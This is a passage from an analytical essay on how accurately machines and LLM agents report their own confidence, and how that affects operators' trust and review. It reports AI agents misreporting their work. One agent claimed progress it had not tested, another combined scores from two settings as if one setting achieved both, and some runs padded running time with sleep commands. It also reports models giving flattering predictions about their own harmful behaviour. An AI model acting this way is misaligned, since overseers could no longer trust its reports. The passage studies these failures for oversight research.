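| 70% | Yes | 29.1% | 72.7% | 12.5 |
| 80% | Yes | 31.6% | 80.4% | 8.0 |

Without help, ten points of overconfidence raised the misuse rate by 13 points, a large effect (d ≈ 1.0, calculated from the published means and standard deviations). The gain in accuracy from working with the system fell by 4.7 points (d ≈ 0.6), although its advice was equally good. Underconfidence did about as much damage through disuse.

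Only 26% of the people with the overconfident system recognised that it was overconfident. This doesn't show that the rest were careless, because participants had only ten practice tasks and no feedback. Even with full feedback, someone would need about 110 tasks to have an 80% chance of telling a system that is right 70% of the time from one that is right 80% of the time, using a test with a 5% false alarm rate.

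With help, 74% recognised the overconfidence, and the misuse rate fell to about the level of the well-calibrated group. But disuse rose by seven points, and the gain in accuracy hardly changed. Participants had lowered their trust in the system's answers as well as in its confidence, even though the answers were as good as before. An operator who learns that a machine is overconfident therefore needs to know by how much, and how accurate its answers are.

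The errors in *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* (2025) were less regular. Participants worked with two image classifiers, each right 80% of the time. One used its softmax probability as its confidence, which was often high even for wrong answers. The other used a separate network that had learned to predict whether an answer was right. Trust was about 40% higher with the second classifier, and team performance about 5% higher. The study had only two rounds of eight participants. The software also used its confidence to decide when to ask for help, so part of the benefit may have come from better-timed requests rather than the displayed figure. The paper cites Yeh and Wickens (2001) for the point that unreliable cues can worsen the trust they were meant to correct.

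### When observed accuracy protects the operator

Other evidence suggests that people pay more attention to a machine's performance than to its stated confidence. In the experiment by Conlon and colleagues, participants rated a robot that drove well as much more reliable and capable than one that often moved at random, by 1.0 and 1.13 standard deviations. Ratings were only slightly higher with accurate reports than with no reports, and the difference was not statistically significant. Ingram and colleagues (2021) found that trust in an image classifier depended largely on its accuracy and did not increase when they displayed its confidence. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), stated confidence did not strongly predict when people handed questions over to an AI partner. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) found that a model's accuracy mattered more to users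 than how faithful its explanations were to the model.

These results are compatible with those on false confidence, because a trust rating sums up a whole series of tasks, while the decision to take over concerns the next one. Conlon's participants could judge from experience that a robot drove badly in general, but they couldn't see the craters on the next map, so the report was the only forecast they had.

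*Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) shows that people can learn to correct for a false report if they get enough feedback. In each of 50 trials, the 200 participants saw an AI system's answer and its stated confidence, judged whether the answer was right, and immediately found out whether it was. Half of the answers were wrong. In the overconfident condition, participants at first accepted 62% of the wrong answers. In the last ten trials they accepted 19%, and 87% of their judgements were right, up from 55% in the first ten.

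The researchers describe this learning with a simple model. If c is the stated confidence and v is the accuracy that a person expects, then

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

Here b is the person's general trust in the system and w is how strongly the person responds to its stated confidence. At the average starting values, b = 0.60 and w = 0.69, a report of 90% leads a person to expect 89% accuracy, so a newcomer takes the robot's confident report almost at face value. After each answer, the person adjusts b and w in proportion to the difference between the expected accuracy and what happened, so someone who never learns the outcome can't adjust them.

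Overconfidence was relatively easy to correct in this experiment because the system was still more confident when it was right. Participants only had to wait for a higher confidence figure before trusting the system's answer. In another condition, the researchers reversed the signal so that high confidence meant a probable error, and 44% of participants failed to learn the pattern, compared with less than 15% in each of the other conditions. The robot reports 90.4% for every ten-move delivery, so feedback can teach the dispatcher only the average success rate.

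Experience therefore protects operators best when they give the machine similar tasks often, learn the results quickly and can see a failure when it happens. The search-and-rescue operators had these advantages. They came to trust their robots by watching them work, and trusted them sooner when the runs were on courses similar to ones they had completed themselves. The officers of the Royal Majesty had used GPS for years, but it had mostly either worked or failed noticeably, so they had learned nothing about silent failures. They got their first unmistakable sign of this one when the ship ran aground.

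An operator can get some of this protection by checking results whether or not the machine is confident. Suppose a failed delivery is invisible until someone inspects it. Ten results are usually enough to expose the robot with the wrong slip rate. A dispatcher who inspects every delivery from the start will have ten results after about six or seven failures, while one who inspects every tenth delivery will have them after about 65 failures. But a dispatcher who stops inspecting after the first ten deliveries will miss any fault that develops later, such as a cable that comes loose after three years.

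## Self-reports by more capable agents

The delivery robot computes its report from a model of moves and slips that engineers can inspect. An AI agent built on a large language model, a neural network that learns from vast amounts of text, usually has no separate model of that kind. It acts by writing commands and reading their results, and if an operator asks for its chance of success, it generates a figure the same way it generates any other text. More capable agents fail less often, but an operator also needs to know whether these agents' reports are more accurate.

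Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested such figures on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of real software problems. A solution changes about 107 lines of code in four files on average, and automated tests decide whether it works. Agents based on GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted the tasks. Another agent based on the same model then estimated the chance of success under different conditions:

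- Before the attempt, it could read the task and the existing code but not run or change anything.
- During the attempt, it read the work so far after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps.
- After the attempt, it read the finished patch, which is the proposed change to the code.
- In another version of the review, it had to look for bugs in the patch before giving an estimate.

| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate before | Average estimate after | Average estimate after looking for bugs |
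|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

All these averages are far too high. The best Brier score in the study was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 an agent would have scored by reporting 50% for every task. The errors also leaned toward overconfidence, with 62% of estimates on failed tasks at 70% or higher and only 11% of estimates on solved tasks below 30%.

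### Why a later estimate was not a better one

An operator could still use inflated estimates if they were higher for good work than for bad. The usual measure of this is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5. Estimates made before the attempt had an AUROC of 0.62 for GPT, 0.64 for Claude and 0.53 for Gemini. For estimates made after the attempt, with the finished patch to read, the figures were 0.58, 0.55 and 0.51. The differences are too small to establish with 100 tasks, but the AUROC was lower after the attempt for all three models.

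Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from the difficulty of the task. One task involved a new dark-mode setting in a web browser. Before the attempt, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success and identified the main risk, that the solver would need to know the exact name of a setting in another program. Afterwards, the reviewing agent found the patch's logic sound and estimated 82%, but the patch failed.

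The agents' estimates of their chance of success fell during the attempt in 71% of tasks for GPT and 97% for Claude. Claude's average estimate dropped from 58% to 17%, below its true success rate. But confidence fell about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed, so an operator who stopped every attempt in which confidence fell would also have stopped many successful ones.

Asking reviewers to look for bugs reduced the overestimate by 13 to 15 percentage points. In one case, a reviewer gave a reasonable-looking one-line patch an 85% chance of working. A reviewer told to look for bugs gave it 25% because it noticed that a later step would still drop the new data field, and the patch did fail. For Claude and Gemini, the instruction lowered estimates more on bad patches than on good ones, although the sample is too small to be sure. For GPT, it lowered them by 12 points on bad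 patches and 11 on good ones, which brings the average estimate closer to the actual success rate but doesn't help anyone choose between patches.

The study covers only programming, and Gemini solved just 22 of the tasks. The reviewers also couldn't run the code, which a careful human reviewer would probably do first.

### Progress reports without progress

In *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026), some agents were overconfident even though they could test their work. Each of the five tasks came from a 2025 machine-learning paper. The researchers removed the paper's method, and the agent had to beat the best method that remained. An agent based on GPT-5 did this in one of 15 runs.

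In another run, an agent worked on a method for training simulated robots, with a hint about the original solution. After one change, it wrote "Returns should improve substantially", but the returns, which are the scores the trained robots earn, stayed near zero. It later described its work as "in strong state" when the average return was about 17, compared with 3,395 for the method it had to beat. The agent could run the official grading program at any time, but it made its confident statements after editing code or starting a job, not after a test.

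Another agent, Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.5, watched a training program whose log had stopped at 12:57. Over the next eight hours it checked the log at least six times and found the same timestamp and file size. It noted that the timestamp was stuck but decided that the computer was probably buffering the output, when in fact the program had crashed. The second officer of the Royal Majesty reasoned in much the same way when he supposed that the radar had missed the buoy.

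Garikaparthi and colleagues report this overconfidence in many runs but don't count how often confident statements turned out to be wrong, so these cases show how the failure happens without establishing how common it is. In the successful run, the agent kept track of its results and made limited, targeted changes.

### Calibration across model generations

The agents in both studies are no longer the newest, so it matters whether calibration improves from one generation to the next. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) compared models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families. Before each of 1,140 short programming tasks, the model estimated its chance of success. Every model was overconfident. Among the Claude models, the overestimate shrank steadily as general ability increased, and AUROC also seemed to improve. The Llama and GPT models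 showed no trend in either measure, though several of them had a higher AUROC than most Claude models.

On 499 longer software tasks, Barkan and colleagues asked the working agent for a new estimate after every step. The Claude Sonnet models became more confident as they worked, while Kaddour and colleagues found the opposite for Claude Opus 4.5. The difference may come from the method, since Kaddour's estimates came from a separate agent told to look for signs of confusion. In both studies, however, Claude's later estimates separated successes from failures less well than its early ones. Most of the OpenAI models that Barkan and colleagues tested got better at separating them during the task. Only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten models, became much less overconfident.

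Results for short questions are better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, some of which only someone who had been in a particular place could answer. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest Brier scores, 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly underconfident on all four types of question. Larger models did better than smaller ones of the same generation, and GPT-5 did better with more reasoning. But the recent Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score, 0.367, which is worse than the 0.188 that random guesses with a stated confidence of 25% would have scored.

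Size also helped on tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a terminal. *Blind Spots* (2026) measured the gap between the success rate models predicted before acting and the rate they achieved. The gap was 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2, the best of them, and 38 for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. On a harder set of tasks, every model lowered its prediction, but by less than its success rate fell, so the gaps grew by two or three points.

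A leading model can also lack a particular kind of self-knowledge. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents to work for a set time, from about a minute to 60 hours. GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of runs, compared with 39% for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol and 4% for Anthropic's Fable 5.1. When the agents predicted how long a task would take, they mostly overestimated, so the direction of an agent's error depends on what it has to predict.

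### Inside knowledge or outside inference

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues asked whether a language model can predict if it will answer a question correctly. They called the predicted probability P(IK), for "probability that I know". The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) calls their results promising but notes that such predictions are hard to extend to unfamiliar kinds of questions. Kaddour and colleagues extended the idea from predicting correct answers to predicting success at a task.

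A model could make good predictions of this sort through privileged access, meaning information about its own internal states that an outside observer lacks. It could also infer the answer from evidence anyone could use, such as how hard the question looks. If it only infers, an operator could get an equally good estimate from somebody else, and the model's confident tone is no sign of inside knowledge.

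Researchers can test whether a model has special access to its own state by giving a different model the same evidence. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) applied this test to temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. A model wrote a sentence and then judged whether its own temperature was high or low. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), another model that saw the same prompt and sentence judged just as well. A model told to write a "crazy" sentence generally reported a high temperature, whatever the real setting.

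Tests of whether models know when they are right give similar results. In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), Qwen2.5-72B was better than Llama3-70B at predicting whether Llama3-70B's answers were correct. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) raises a fair objection to such comparisons. Different models often fail on the same questions, so an outside model can predict well from its own difficulties, which could hide any private knowledge the first model has. The paper therefore also tests models on questions where their results differ. When a model predicted its own correctness better than other models could, it tended to predict theirs better too, which suggests general skill rather than self-knowledge.

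Some evidence suggests that models have internal access to information about themselves. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the overall record mixed, but describes an experiment by Binder and colleagues in which a model trained to predict its own behaviour did better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) reserves the word "introspection" for a model's access to its own internal states. He added the activity pattern for a concept, such as writing in capital letters, to a model's internal activity and asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. In some trials, the model named the concept.

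Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, repeated this with openly available models and added a condition in which only the text of the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Models that had detected the internal changes often reported one in this condition too, and they couldn't reliably tell the two cases apart when offered both answers. They may therefore notice that something is odd without knowing what. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) held the visible text fixed and located internal components that influence whether a model reports an internal change. This is good evidence that internal states can cause a report, but it falls far short of showing that a model can know whether a software patch works.

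In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked 12 models, counting versions with and without reasoning separately, to predict their own behaviour in nine tests, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer under pressure. Predictions based only on a description of the situation had an average correlation of 0.04 with actual behaviour. Giving the models the exact test questions raised this to 0.24, but they did about as well (0.28) when asked about "capable AI agents in general". The most advanced models were no better at predicting themselves than smaller ones. When asked about "you", the models also gave flattering answers, predicting rates of harmful behaviour 15 points lower than for AI agents in general.

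Models mostly found the same subjects hard, so almost nothing about a model's plain ability was specific to that model. A model's predictions of its own results, made from the exact questions, had a correlation of 0.43 with those results, while the average results of other models had a correlation of 0.83 with them. An outside model that read the record of a model's past behaviour also made better predictions than the model itself did from the same record.

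### The case for expecting safer reports

More capable agents may report on their work more accurately. Larger models are better calibrated, at least on short questions, and capable agents may also test their own work more. Running a program gives evidence that reading it can't, so Kaddour's results probably understate how accurately an agent could report on its work if it were allowed to run code. But the agents in *ResearchGym* had a grading program and often didn't use it before making confident statements. Tests that an agent writes can also repeat its mistakes, such as misreading whether the client wants prices with or without tax.

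Agents could also learn from scored forecasts. Barkan and colleagues offered models nine programming contracts in a row and told them the result of each one they accepted. A contract paid a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure, and each model could solve half of the tasks. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted only about half of the offers, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and roughly broke even. Even after seeing its failures, every model still predicted success more than half the time. Sonnet earned more because it became more cautious, without getting better at telling which tasks it could solve.

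Training on outcomes is more direct. *CALIBER* (2026) trains models to state their confidence both before and after reasoning. This improved calibration on two sets of questions unlike the training material, although clear errors remained. Kaddour and colleagues instead fitted a curve that converts GPT's stated estimates into observed success rates, which cut its average calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. But the curve can't improve how well the estimates rank likely successes above likely failures, so with an AUROC of 0.58 the corrected reports would mostly stay near 35%.

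An agent's confidence can score well over a whole run without predicting failure at the start. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) examined a small untrained agent on simulated household tasks. Its confidence had an AUROC of about 0.78 over all steps together, but at the first step it was exactly 50% for every task. Because successful and failed attempts differ in length, even a simple step counter can score well over a whole run. An operator deciding whether to assign a task needs the estimate from the first step.

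### The case for expecting more dangerous ones

A more capable agent will probably get harder work. The results in *Blind Spots* support the concern that predicted success rates don't fall as fast as actual ones, although the effect is small, at two or three points. A bigger problem is that the outcomes of hard work can arrive late or not at all. A programming test takes minutes, but a research direction may take years to prove wrong, and until then nobody can score the prediction. Kaddour and colleagues chose programming partly because it has objective results, and the other experiments described here also used tasks that researchers could grade. These experiments therefore give little direct evidence about tasks where grading is the main difficulty.

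Operators may ask other agents to review the work, but this helps less if the reviewers make the same mistakes. In 87% of cases, Kaddour's three models agreed before the attempt on whether the task would succeed, but only 13% of those agreements were correct. Gemini expected success almost every time, so nearly all of these agreements must have been shared predictions of success. When the models looked for bugs, they agreed on only 44% of tasks. This disagreement was useful because it exposed doubts that the earlier consensus had hidden, but when the models did agree, they were right only 38% of the time.

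Having a different company's model rate the work doesn't by itself solve overconfidence. In a small comparison with 25 tasks, GPT and Gemini were both overconfident about their own patches and each other's. Both rated GPT's patches higher, GPT by 23 points and Gemini by 19, so GPT's higher ratings for its own patches aren't clear evidence of favouritism.

Better explanations could make matters worse if they persuade people of wrong answers. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that about 15% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong. For the Llama 3.1 models, strong wording barely indicated whether an answer was right. Plausible work can also mislead an AI reviewer, as when the reviewer raised its estimate from 45% to 82% after reading a failed patch. Neither result shows that the effect grows with capability, but it could if agents improved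 faster at making work look right than at getting it right.

### Fewer failures but more that nobody catches

Even a real improvement can leave an operator worse off. The following figures are illustrative. An agent fails on 20% of its tasks, and the operator reviews all of its work. Review catches 90% of the failures it covers, so uncaught failures are 20% × 10% = 2% of all tasks. A new agent fails on only 5%. Reassured by its reports, the operator reviews a random 10% of its work. Review now catches 9% of the failures, and the uncaught ones make up

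5% × (1 − 0.10 × 0.90) = 4.55%

of all tasks. The agent is four times as reliable, and more than twice as many failures get through.

| Agent's failure rate | Work that the operator reviews | Uncaught failures |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | All of it | 2% |
| 5% | All of it | 0.5% |
| 5% | Two thirds, chosen at random | 2% |
| 5% | 10%, chosen at random | 4.55% |
| 5% | The 10% with the lowest estimates, at an AUROC of 0.64 | About 4.1% |

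The operator could have reviewed only two thirds of the work and still kept uncaught failures at 2%. The last row uses the agent's reports to decide what to review. It assumes that the estimates for successes and failures follow bell curves with equal spread, and it uses the best AUROC from Kaddour's main comparison. Under these assumptions, the lowest-rated tenth of the work contains only about a fifth of the failures. To bring uncaught failures back to 2%, that tenth would have to contain two thirds of the failures, which requires an AUROC of about 0.91.

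The operator may not notice the change for the worse. Review used to find 180 failures in every 1,000 tasks, and now it finds between four and five. The agent has improved fourfold, and the rest of the drop comes from reviewing fewer tasks, but the operator may see a fortyfold improvement. Dividing the failures found by the number of tasks reviewed corrects this error, since 4.5 failures caught in 100 reviews imply a failure rate of about 5%. This works only if the reviewed tasks are a random sample, not if the operator reviews just the work in which the agent reports low confidence.

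### What a useful report would contain

A useful report would show the operator where its figure comes from. It might read as follows, again with invented figures:

> The estimated chance that this change will pass the client's tests is 80%. In the past three months, 100 changes to this program had estimates between 75% and 85%, and 60 of them passed. The client's testers wrote the tests and ran them after the agent had finished. The estimate assumes that the test database matches the live one, which nobody has checked since June.

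The operator can now see that 60% is a better estimate than 80%, and that 100 results leave a margin of about ten points either way. The operator can also check the stated assumption before approving the change. The record of outcomes partly accounts for unlisted assumptions.

The record also has to be that of the agent making the report. Blandfort and Pawar found that training a model on its own past behaviour changed that behaviour, so the model was partly describing how it behaved before the training. Results from before an update are still useful evidence, but the report should show how many come from the current version and from tasks like the new one.

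The report should name whoever scored the outcomes because agents can misstate their own results. In one *ResearchGym* run, an agent tested two settings of its method, one good at finding captions for images and the other good at finding images for captions. Each setting was nearly useless at the other task. The agent reported the best score from each as if one setting had achieved both, and the researchers discarded the results after checking them. In *AgentTime*, the clock and the grading program ran outside the agent's control, so it could read the time but not alter the record.

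Even a score from outside can mislead if it measures the wrong thing. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko reviewed 158 GPT-6 Astra runs and found 14 that included a command to sleep after the agent appeared to have finished. Anyone relying on running times alone would count that waiting as work.
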